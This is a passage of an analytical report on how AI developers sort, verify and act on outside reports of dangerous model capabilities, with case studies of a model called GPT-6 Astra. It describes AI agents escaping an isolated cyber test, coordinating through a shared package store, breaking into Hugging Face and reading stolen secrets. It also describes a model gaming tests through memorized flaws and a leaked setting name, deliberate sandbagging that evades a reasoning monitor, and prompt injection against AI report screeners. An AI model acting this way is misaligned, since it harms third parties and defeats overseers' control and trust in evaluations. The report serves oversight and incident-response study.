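The tree avoids both problems by comparing every model with the tools available in one fixed year, 2021, which is also the baseline OpenAI uses for biology. But after enough progress, every new model will add "a lot", and question 2 will no longer help sort reports. The company will then have to choose a later year, and its reason should be that defences have improved, not that the queue is too long. Someone should also reread the log by subject every month or so, because three minor reports about planning an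 experiment, obtaining materials and fixing a failed procedure may together describe a serious capability.

### Why most forwarded reports are false

Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports in a year and 10 of them are real. A good screener passes 90% of the real reports to the experts and only 5% of the false ones. The experts therefore receive 9 real reports and about 50 false ones (5% of 990), so only about 15% of the reports that reach them are real.

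Many people are surprised that most of the reports a screener flags can be false even when it is right at least 90% of the time. This happens because false reports are so much more common than real ones that the small fraction flagged by mistake outnumbers the real reports, even when the screener catches nearly all of them.

The company can change the mix by making the screener stricter or more lenient. These figures are also invented and are based on four hours of expert time per forwarded report.

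| Cut-off | Real reports passed | False reports passed | Share that are true | Real reports missed | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: passes 60% of real, 1% of false | 6 | 10 | 38% | 4 | 64 |
| Middle: passes 90% of real, 5% of false | 9 | 50 | 15% | 1 | 234 |
| Lenient: passes 99% of real, 20% of false | 9.9 | 198 | 5% | 0.1 | 832 |

Moving from the strict cut-off to the middle one finds three more real reports for 170 extra hours, or about 57 hours each. Moving from middle to lenient takes about 660 hours for each additional real report. Those hours are worth spending on a report that would prevent a pandemic, but not on one about a slightly better phishing email. The cut-off should therefore depend on severity, which is why, in the tree, an expert reviews an uncheckable claim only if the harm would be catastrophic.

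Good screening can therefore still produce a low share of true reports among those passed to experts. Judging sorters by how often experts confirm their reports would push them towards the strict cut-off, where four in ten real reports never reach an expert.

### What overload looks like

The non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) sorts reports of child sexual abuse material on a much larger scale. US law requires online companies to report any such material they find to NCMEC's CyberTipline, and NCMEC passes the reports to the police. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the line received 21.3 million reports that year. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 of them, or one in 400, as urgent.

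Amazon sent more than a million of the 2025 reports after scanning material from the public web that it planned to use to train AI models. It later had people review the reports, found that 99.6% were false positives and withdrew 1,093,671 of them, leaving 4,376 that were genuine. Most reports were false positives because genuine cases were much rarer than scanner errors, not because the scanner was especially inaccurate. Amazon had scanned billions of items, and even if the total was only two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged about one in 1,800.

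Amazon deliberately set the scanner to flag material broadly, using what it called an "over-inclusive threshold", according to legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. That choice is defensible if someone checks the results before sending them, but here the checking came afterwards. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned of the false positives only in January 2026. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not contain enough information to act on.

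For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn et al., 2024), Stanford University researchers interviewed 66 people at technology companies, NCMEC, police forces and elsewhere. Police officers were overwhelmed by the volume of reports, but their main difficulty was telling reports apart. Two reports might each describe someone uploading a single image, with nothing in either to show that one would lead nowhere and the other to a child who was being abused. Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest in the US range from 5% to 7.6%, and many interviewees thought that full investigation would uncover more abusers than that.

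*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes a typical morning for an imaginary detective with eight new reports. The detective spends half an hour on a disturbing video before realising that the suspect had already been referred to another police force under a nearly identical username. Three more reports, which take fifteen minutes to close, concern a well-known meme that is illegal to share but was posted as a joke. The detective gets a search warrant to open the file in another report and finds the same meme.

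Capability reports will never number in the tens of millions, and companies have no comparable legal duty to report every suspicion. But duplicates, missing details and reports that look alike would cause trouble even in a much smaller queue.

Reports to bug bounty programs are closer to what an AI developer receives. In the best-known case, the curl project, which makes a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying for reports of flaws at the end of January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had complained for months about AI-written submissions describing flaws that did not exist. By his count, about one in twenty submissions in 2025 described a real vulnerability. A volunteer may need hours to disprove a plausible report that a chatbot can write in a minute.

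The same flood would hurt an AI developer even if its screener stayed just as good. With 4,000 more false reports, the screener in the earlier example would still pass 9 real ones, but it would also pass about 250 false ones. The share of forwarded reports that are true would fall from 15% to 3.5%, and experts who find 28 false alarms for every real case may stop reading carefully.

### Trusted reporters, better forms and AI screening

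O’Brien and colleagues suggest giving an electronic signature to reliable reporters, such as AI companies, professional evaluators and recognised experts, to mark their reports as high priority. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 reports come from these trusted reporters and include 8 of the 10 real ones. With the same screener, about 77% of the trusted reports that reach the experts would be real, compared with under 4% of the other reports that reach them, so the experts would be right to read the trusted reports first.

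The danger is that staff never get to the other reports, which include the remaining two real ones. Rich Barton-Cooper might have had no trusted status when he emailed xAI about a jailbreak and got an automated reply. A reporter with a good reputation can also send bad reports. Amazon would presumably have qualified for a signature and then sent a million false positives marked as high priority. Trust should therefore depend on how a reporter's earlier reports turned out, and probably on the subject as well, since an excellent record in virology gives a laboratory no special standing on cyberattacks.

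Standard forms help when senders fill them in. If a company ticks the box for a suspected meme, NCMEC labels the report as informational and the police can easily set it aside, but many companies don't tick it. NCMEC found that more than 10% of industry reports in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offence took place, and it named the companies with the worst records. Three of them, including Amazon's AI division, have since improved. This suggests that it is worth telling senders what their reports lack, though public embarrassment may also have contributed to the improvement.

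An ambiguous label on a reporting form can mislead people. The CyberTipline form has a single box labelled "Generative AI". In the first half of 2025 Amazon ticked it on 380,000 reports because it had found the material while checking AI training data. Newspapers and politicians took the figure as evidence of vast numbers of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn points out that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, and that the public didn't learn this for six months. A box labelled "biological risk" on a capability form would be just as ambiguous. It could mean that someone asked the model about a virus, that the model answered, or that an expert tested the answer and found it useful. The form should ask about each separately.

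Developers can use an AI model to read large numbers of AI-written reports. The model can find duplicates, translate reports and ask the sender for missing details within seconds, and mistakes in these tasks do fairly little harm. Letting it reject reports is riskier because it may reject real ones. Suppose a model rechecks the 59 reports that the first screener passed, and lets through 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. The experts now receive 18 reports, of which 45% are real, but the two stages together have missed about 2 of the 10 real reports, compared with 1 for the first screener alone.

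A second screener will remove far fewer false reports if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Confident technical writing, for example, may fool both. An AI screener also has its own weaknesses. The sender can hide instructions in the report that tell the screener to mark it as urgent. The screener may refuse to read a detailed account of a weapon, which is the kind of report that matters most. It may also dismiss a claimed capability as impossible because no earlier model has had it.

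For these reasons, only a person should reject claims of catastrophic harm, at least until the company knows how often its screener is wrong. Checking a sample of the rejected reports won't reveal much. In the original example, the screener rejects about 940 reports, one of which is real, and someone who rereads 50 of them has about a 5% chance of finding it. A better test is to disguise some old reports that proved to be true, add them to the queue and count how many the screener passes on.

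## Checking whether a reported capability is real

An expert who receives a report has to find out whether the model can do what the finder says, and how much that matters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how leading developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities. Most of its advice also applies to outside claims, but the company must first secure the evidence and repeat the finder's test. The table below combines these steps into one procedure. The resources listed are rough estimates, and a simple claim may need much less.

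| Step | Model access | Computing power | Facilities | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | A saved copy of the exact version | Almost none | Encrypted storage with a short access list | Security staff |
| Reproduce the result | The finder's version, settings and route | About what the finder used | Cyber: an isolated test network. Biology: usually none | An engineer who runs evaluations |
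| Rule out luck, leaked answers and error | Full transcripts; a search of the training data | Several times what the finder used | As above | A statistician and a subject expert |
| Find the ceiling | A version trained not to refuse | Usually the most of any step | As above, with stronger isolation | People who trained the model, and a subject expert |
| Measure uplift | A version that volunteers can use safely | Little | Cyber: a test network. Biology: possibly a laboratory with harmless organisms | Trial designers, a subject expert and volunteers |
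| Compare with a threat model and threshold | None | None | None | Someone who studies attackers, and someone who knows the policy |
| Record confidence and dissent | None | None | The same encrypted storage | Everyone who took part |

### Repeating the finder's test

The company should save the model itself along with the prompts, settings and outputs, because developers update their models often. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A company that received a report about one version and tested the other might reach the wrong conclusion.

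The difference could also be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version was probably better, since it also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

Few people need to see all the evidence. The engineer who repeats a test needs the prompts, but a manager deciding whether to pay for more computing time only needs a summary. The engineer should start with the same access and safeguards as the person who reported the capability. Switching off the safeguards straight away would show what the model can do, but not whether the report was accurate.

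Repeating a cyber test can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and the AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in its own routine cyber testing. So even a quick check needs to run on a network the model can't get out of.

### Luck, leaked answers and mistakes

In the virologist's invented report, the model averaged 41 correct answers out of 60 and the specialists averaged 25. A different set of 60 questions might have been easier or harder for the model, and the usual margin of error for a score like this is about 7 questions either way. The specialists' average is well outside that margin, so luck in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gap. Asking each question five times doesn't shrink the margin much, because there are still only 60 questions.

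The reviewer should also ask which results the finder left out. A finder who runs twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a misleadingly good result, has a 64% chance of getting at least one such result. If the finder reports only that result, the evidence looks much stronger than it is.

Leaked answers are harder to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives an example from ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra received the details of a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then took control of the program using a different flaw, from 2024, that it had memorized. Astra got a perfect score on the test, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

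That attack worked, and a criminal could use it against a target that hadn't installed the 2024 fix. But it is little evidence that Astra can exploit flaws it has never read about, so OpenAI built a new test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra did well on that test too, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

A leak can also come from the test's own software. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some trial versions of Astra worked out that only one would, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts, and a reviewer who looked only at scores would have missed it.

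Honest mistakes are common even among experts. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that they had given it a copy without some of the protections in the public release. The first result therefore applied only to a version that nobody uses, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release.

### Finding the ceiling

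The company has to try harder than the finder did, because a finder may stop once a model has done something alarming, while an attacker has reason to continue. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching the effort to a realistic attacker's resources, which might allow anything from copying a jailbreak off the internet to retraining the model to remove its restrictions. It suggests keeping a version of the model that rarely refuses, perhaps with extra training in the dangerous subject, and asking the staff who trained the model how to get the best performance from it. It also recommends leaving a margin for improvement, because people keep finding better techniques after a release.

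How evaluators score refusals can reverse a test's conclusion. Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions (63%) on a test of the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, which is below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. But it refused all or part of another 16. OpenAI counts these as correct to be cautious, which gives 54 out of 60, or 90%. Leaving them out, as SecureBio does in its tests, gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. Testing a version that doesn't refuse would be better than either adjustment.

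A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, though it caught nearly all of the previous model's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it sandbags without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did, which makes any low score somewhat less reassuring.

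### When the test fails

Failing to reproduce a result is weak evidence that the capability doesn't exist. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of server in 2% of attempts, and the company tries 50 times. The chance that all 50 attempts fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and if they do, the company might close a true report.

If the reviewer initially thought it equally likely that the model succeeds 2% of the time and that it never succeeds, fifty failed attempts should lower the probability that the capability is real from 50% to about 27%. That is still far too high to ignore if the harm would be catastrophic.

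The company would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. In a cyber test that the UK institute published in December 2026, the median cost of a successful run was $168. At that price, 149 attempts would cost about $25,000, which is a small sum for a frontier developer and one that a serious attacker could probably afford too.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Fifty attempts with the same bad prompt provide little more information than one, and if the test network has a broken server, even a thousand attempts may fail. Varying the prompts and tools is usually better than repeating the same run. The reviewer should also show the finder the failed attempt and ask what is different, which takes almost no effort.

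Partial success is useful evidence too. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts, but it averaged 22 steps across all attempts. A reviewer who recorded only the failures would have missed how far the model got.

### Measuring uplift

A real capability may still add little to what people can already do. The most direct way to find out is a trial in which beginners attempt the same task, some with the model and others with existing tools. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the result depends on how much time participants have, whether they can use outside resources, how experienced they are, and whether they are paid to do well. A one-hour trial with unmotivated volunteers is therefore a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do with the model.

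Trials like this need a lot of people. Suppose 10% of beginners can complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and the model would double that to 20%. The trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company could run 400 people through an online hacking exercise in a few days, but it would struggle to find laboratory space and supervisors for 400 beginners.

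Companies therefore often compare the model with experts instead. Astra scored 56% on the virology questions that OpenAI uses, which come from a set on which 36 experts averaged 22%. This takes far less time than a trial but measures something different, because a model might know more than a virologist and still be little help to a beginner who can't tell which question to ask or who keeps contaminating the samples.

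### Thresholds, confidence and dissent

Next, the reviewer has to connect the result to a way of causing harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common methods, each slower and more realistic than the last. The first is to compare the model with an earlier one that the company has already judged safe. If the new model is better, the company can use the second method, which is to test whether the model removes a bottleneck, something that currently stops most people from carrying out an attack. The third is to simulate a large part of the attack from start to finish.

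The virologist's report is about a bottleneck, because fixing failed experiments is one of the hardest tasks for beginners. It doesn't show whether a beginner could obtain the materials or work safely. The Forum also warns that experts may choose the wrong bottleneck, and that testing one model at a time can miss what an attacker could do using two models with different strengths.

The final record should give a level of confidence for each part of the claim, because a single verdict of "confirmed" or "not confirmed" would leave out how confidence varies between the parts and where reviewers disagree. For example, the reviewers might be 95% confident that the virology result is real, 70% confident that the model would help a beginner in a laboratory, and 40% confident that the result puts the model over the company's threshold. They might add that one of the three virologists disagrees because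 the questions only cover common viruses. Whoever signs off the decision can then see the disagreement and order a test to settle it.

### How OpenAI assessed Astra

OpenAI's assessment of Astra is the best public example of a company reaching a finding under uncertainty. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. OpenAI based this conclusion on expert judgement and on internal tests from the previous few days, which had found large improvements in programming and hacking. It gave no scores and didn't say who the experts were or what they had looked at.

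Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws that nobody knew about and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems and without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

A few days of testing would give little support for saying that Astra met either condition, but may be enough to say that nobody could confidently rule this out. OpenAI made only the weaker claim, which let it act within a day of reaching its conclusion.

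A company that says it "cannot rule out" a capability has to act as if the model might have it. OpenAI therefore began adding the safeguards for a Critical model immediately, while Astra was still in development. It tightened the security of the model's files and test environments, stopped any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, paused some training, and monitored every Astra agent, including those in training and testing. It also said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

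OpenAI also didn't say in the announcement when it would make a final decision or what evidence would change its mind, and it didn't promise to keep the model private. On 18 August it was still calling the evidence "preliminary".

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. By then OpenAI had the results of the fresh test, which contained 20 serious flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Its experts had also watched Astra attack the browser and the core of a well-defended operating system. They could check the model's results and stop it for safety reasons, but not give it ideas. Astra could browse the web and use up to 64 copies of itself. Within 12 hours, it found a way to take full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

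An outside company, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, Elite. According to the system card, Irregular saw "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets".

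Irregular's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of the browser and the operating system. They could both be right, since Irregular's tests had no public internet access and the two companies may define "fully hardened" differently. The threshold is also open to interpretation, because one browser and one operating system may not count as "many" critical systems. Someone could therefore accept all of OpenAI's results and still doubt that Astra met the first condition. OpenAI was right to publish Irregular's result alongside its own.

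### The UK institute's test

Stronger outside evidence came on 1 December 2026, after Astra and an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, were public. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had deliberately left weaknesses in its earlier networks, but the models had to find their own way into this one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

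| Model | Networks compromised | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. The results bear most directly on the condition about planning and carrying out a new attack from start to finish.

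Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake by the institute gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting inside. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no security staff to notice an attack and respond. The institute had also turned off the model's cyber safeguards.

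GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it can usually beat this network under these conditions. Even allowing for luck, its true success rate is probably at least 78%. But every run had the same setup error, so repeating the test couldn't correct it, and we can't tell from the results how often the model could break in from outside. The institute plans to test that separately from what a model can do once it is inside.

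The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol also need careful interpretation. The institute noted that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. It describes the Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the same reason.

### Why biology takes longer

Hacking is unusually easy to test. A computer can check whether a model got into a network, and the company can then reset the network and repeat the test. In biology, the equivalent final test would be to make a dangerous pathogen, which nobody should do. Researchers instead have to test parts of the process on harmless substitutes and then debate how well the results apply to dangerous pathogens.

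Developers can save time by checking a model's answers against experiments that someone has already done. OpenAI obtained unpublished measurements of how well the surface proteins of three bat coronaviruses could get into cells from different mammals. Academics had made the measurements using harmless viruses that couldn't reproduce. Astra had to predict the results without having seen them. It scored 0.42, and a version that doesn't refuse scored 0.45, both well below the warning level of 0.75.

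OpenAI set that warning level after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls it preliminary. Nobody knows whether a model that scored 0.75 could help design a dangerous virus, or whether one that scored 0.45 couldn't.

Checking a reported capability can soon require laboratory work, as SecureBio's tests of Astra show. One tested whether models could help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers use. A version of Astra trained not to refuse gave the first answer that SecureBio had ever awarded full marks. Experts who reviewed it doubted how efficient and reliable the method would be, so they couldn't tell whether it would work in practice. Finding out might take a sensitive experiment, and a company would have to decide whether the result was worth the risk of running it.

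OpenAI's current biology rating reflects this uncertainty. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests that OpenAI uses for its High threshold, but two of those three may now be too easy to be informative. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, and says laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching this threshold, and more than a year later the rating was still precautionary. The cyber rating took less than a month to confirm.

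### Acting before the evidence is complete

Restricting a model before confirming a report can be worthwhile because waiting can cost much more than a false alarm. Suppose a month's restriction would cost $20 million and that, if the reported capability is real, there is a 5% chance that someone would use it that month to cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage from a real capability is then $500 million, so restricting the model is worthwhile if the report has more than a 4% chance of being true. This assumes that the restriction would prevent all such attacks. If it prevented only half, the threshold would rise to 8%.

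The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that developers may choose to test more models than necessary, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an extra test.

False alarms still matter. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports a year, experts received about 50 false ones. If the company restricted a model for each of these, customers would face about one unnecessary restriction a week, and staff would soon stop taking restrictions seriously. The strict conditions for early restrictions in the previous section's tree guard against this.

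Restrictions can also make people less safe. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies to fix flaws in their systems. The $20 million in the example should include losses from any attacks that succeed because a defender couldn't use the model. When a capability helps defenders a lot, a narrow restriction, such as limiting access to vetted users, will usually be better than switching the capability off.

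The opposite danger is that a company uses the lack of confirmation as a reason to do nothing. There is always another test to run, and in biology it may take a year. Even if everyone is honest, a product manager can reasonably ask for one more study each time a launch delay is proposed, and after four such requests the model has been public for months.

A company can guard against this by deciding in advance what happens if the evidence stays unclear. For instance, it could treat a report of catastrophic harm that passes the first checks as true after 14 days unless the reviewers have found good evidence against it. The company should also write down what evidence would justify lifting the restriction. Otherwise a precaution could become permanent because nobody is responsible for ending it.

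## Handing confirmed findings to the teams that respond

The people who confirm a dangerous capability usually can't do much about it themselves, because other teams run the company's networks, training and product launches. Those teams have their own deadlines. If the reviewers only email their conclusions, the email may sit unread over a weekend while the model keeps running.

A working link between the reports team and a response team has five parts:

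- A named person on each side owns the case, and each has a named deputy.
- Both teams use the same severity levels. Otherwise "high" may mean a possible catastrophe to one team and a repair for next month to the other.
- The receiving team has a time limit for accepting the case. If the limit passes, the case goes to someone more senior.
- The teams have written a response plan beforehand.
- The response team tells the reports team what it did and whether it worked. Without this, the reports team can't answer the finder, or recognise that a new report describes an old problem that somebody failed to fix.

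Deputies can make it much less likely that a finding gets lost. If a finding has to pass through seven people in turn, and each passes it on 95% of the time, it reaches the end about 70% of the time. If a deputy catches four in five of the failures at each step, that rises to 93%.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is the fullest guide to writing the response plan, and it adapts the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents. The company should decide in advance which events trigger a response, who joins it, who makes each decision and who stands in when senior people can't be reached. For example, evidence that someone has used a model to design a new pathogen might trigger an emergency meeting. The company could then limit the model to customers whose safety depends on it and move everyone else to the previous model.

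Staff also need instructions for behaviour that nobody predicted. The paper recommends general severity levels and temporary restrictions that staff can apply while they investigate. It suggests giving the whole process to a security operations centre, a team that typically watches a company's systems day and night. This would provide cover at weekends, although the centre's analysts would need help with a finding about biological viruses.

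### What each response team can do

| Team | What it can do | What it needs from the reports team |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Cut network access, revoke passwords and keys, lock the model's files, search logs for earlier use | The exact version, where it runs and who can use it |
| Safeguards | Block accounts, filter answers, tighten monitoring | The kinds of request that bring out the capability |
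| Training | Pause training, teach the model to refuse, turn the finding into a permanent test | Full transcripts |
| Product | Delay a launch, switch off a feature, move customers to an older model | How long a restriction may last |
| Legal | Preserve records, identify duties to notify | What staff knew and when |
| Policy | Contact government agencies and other defenders | What outsiders could do to reduce the harm |
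| Communications | Answer customers, the finder and the press | Which details would help an attacker |

These teams sometimes want opposite things. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security staff may let an intruder continue for a while to learn who it is and what it wants. Safeguards staff would normally want to block the account immediately. Someone has to settle in advance which team decides, because the intruder can keep acting while they argue. Waiting to block an intruder has probably become riskier now that AI agents can take thousands of actions in a weekend.

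### From limits on some users to full withdrawal

"Deployment corrections" are the changes a developer can make after releasing a model. The 2023 paper sorts them into the five kinds below. It does not cover models with public weights, because most of the restrictions would be unenforceable. The last column gives this report's inference about what a developer could still do with those models.

| Kind of correction | Examples | If the weights are public |
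|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block some people, or serve only approved ones | Works only on the developer's own service |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, or the number of applications built on the model | Works only on the developer's own service |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter answers, stop customers from retraining the model, restrict how far it can act alone | Anyone with a copy can run it without filters and retrain it |
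| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools | Licence terms restrain only people who obey them |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, delete it | The developer's service ends but the copies keep running |

A developer that has published a model's weights can still withhold the next version, ask websites and cloud companies to stop hosting copies, and help defenders prepare. Those steps would inconvenience a casual user but not a determined attacker with suitable computers.

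Even when the developer controls a model, withdrawing it fully gets harder over time. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. If a hospital or an emergency service relies on a model, a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths. The paper therefore recommends that developers and these customers agree beforehand on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

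Partial restrictions can fail too. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, users of a rival's leaked model get past a company's filters, and the company's model gives out a process for developing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the service open only for approved customers, but the leaked model is good enough at hacking to break into their accounts, so the company withdraws its model from everyone.

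The company can restrict an unreleased model without disrupting customers. It can limit which employees and agents use the model, take away its tools, pause its training or lock its files.

### A handover hour by hour

In this invented example, reviewers confirm at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday that an unreleased model can find unknown flaws in common networking software and turn them into working attacks. Two hundred employees can use the model, some agents that run on it have internet access, and its launch is three weeks away.

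| Time | What happens | Who decides | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The head of the reports team phones the security lead on duty and sends a one-page summary | The head of the reports team sets the severity at the top level | The reviewers want one more test before they call |
| 9:30 | The security lead accepts the case, or it goes to the head of security | The security lead | Security calls it a training problem and training calls it a security problem |
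| 10:00 | Security stops every agent that runs the model with internet access, and cuts the number of employees with access from 200 to 10 | The security lead, alone | A researcher asks for an exemption to finish an experiment |
| 11:00 | One person from each of the other six teams joins a call | Nobody; the call is for information | Forty people join and start debating whether the finding is true |
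| 13:00 | Security searches the logs for signs that the model has already used the capability | The security lead | Nobody kept the logs from training |
| 15:00 | Training and safeguards propose conditions for restarting, and product estimates the cost of a delay | A named executive decides on the launch | The executive is on a flight, and the deputy isn't sure of having the authority |
| 17:00 | Legal and policy list the outsiders who need to know | The same executive | Each team waits for the other to approve the wording |
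| 9:00 next day | Security tries to reach the internet from inside the restricted system and sends the result to the reports team | The head of the reports team accepts the result or reopens the case | Everyone assumes that the restriction works |

The restriction comes an hour before the meeting because it is easy to reverse. If the finding turns out to be wrong, 190 people will have lost some working time. If the company held the meeting first, agents would keep internet access until the argument ended.

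The stall at 9:30 is probably the most dangerous, because both teams could have a valid argument. Teams can prevent it by having whoever receives the case keep it until another named person accepts it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well several models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to find the limit of what the models could do. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without the internet, but many of them communicated through a shared store of software packages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

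OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, with times in UTC.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Unknown |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
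| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the package store | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and fixed the known flaws. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't notice | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
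| 19 July | At 12:03 a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test throughout the company |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

The team that saw the warning signs in May was apparently not connected to the people who could act on them. OpenAI says the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July.

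On 27 June the alert reached the right people, and they correctly identified its cause. They also found that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network, but they let the test continue. That may have seemed reasonable, since agents in a hacking test will set off hacking alarms. If the company had decided beforehand to stop the test if any agent left its test area, the staff on duty wouldn't have had to make that judgement on a Saturday.

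The response on 5 July was faster and more thorough, but it addressed a vulnerability rather than the models' capability to find new flaws and share them with each other. Staff removed the shared password and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. The rebuild also happened to clear the message board. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had built another one.

Containment also took longer than the first announcement might suggest. The alert on 19 July came eleven and a half days after agents regained internet access. Staff began stopping the tests another five and a half hours later. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. By 23 July staff reported shutting down all work with that family of models, but they found another copy and shut it down on 29 July.

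In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the attack on OpenAI's own computers but misleading about the intrusion at Hugging Face. KQED reports that Hugging Face had itself shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI made the connection. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that someone had also alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed.

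### What the public record leaves out

Nearly everything known about how warnings moved inside OpenAI comes from the company itself. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and read transcripts from more than a thousand agents, but they studied what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their study did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

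OpenAI hasn't said which team saw the signs in May or whether that team told anyone. It also hasn't said what standard the on-call staff applied on 27 June, who approved the restart on 7 July, or whether its Safety Advisory Group, which oversees its safety framework, heard about any of this before 19 July. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing.

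The right remedy depends on the answers. If the team in May never reported what it saw, OpenAI needs to teach researchers what to report and where. If the team did report it and someone set the report aside, a better reporting form won't help.

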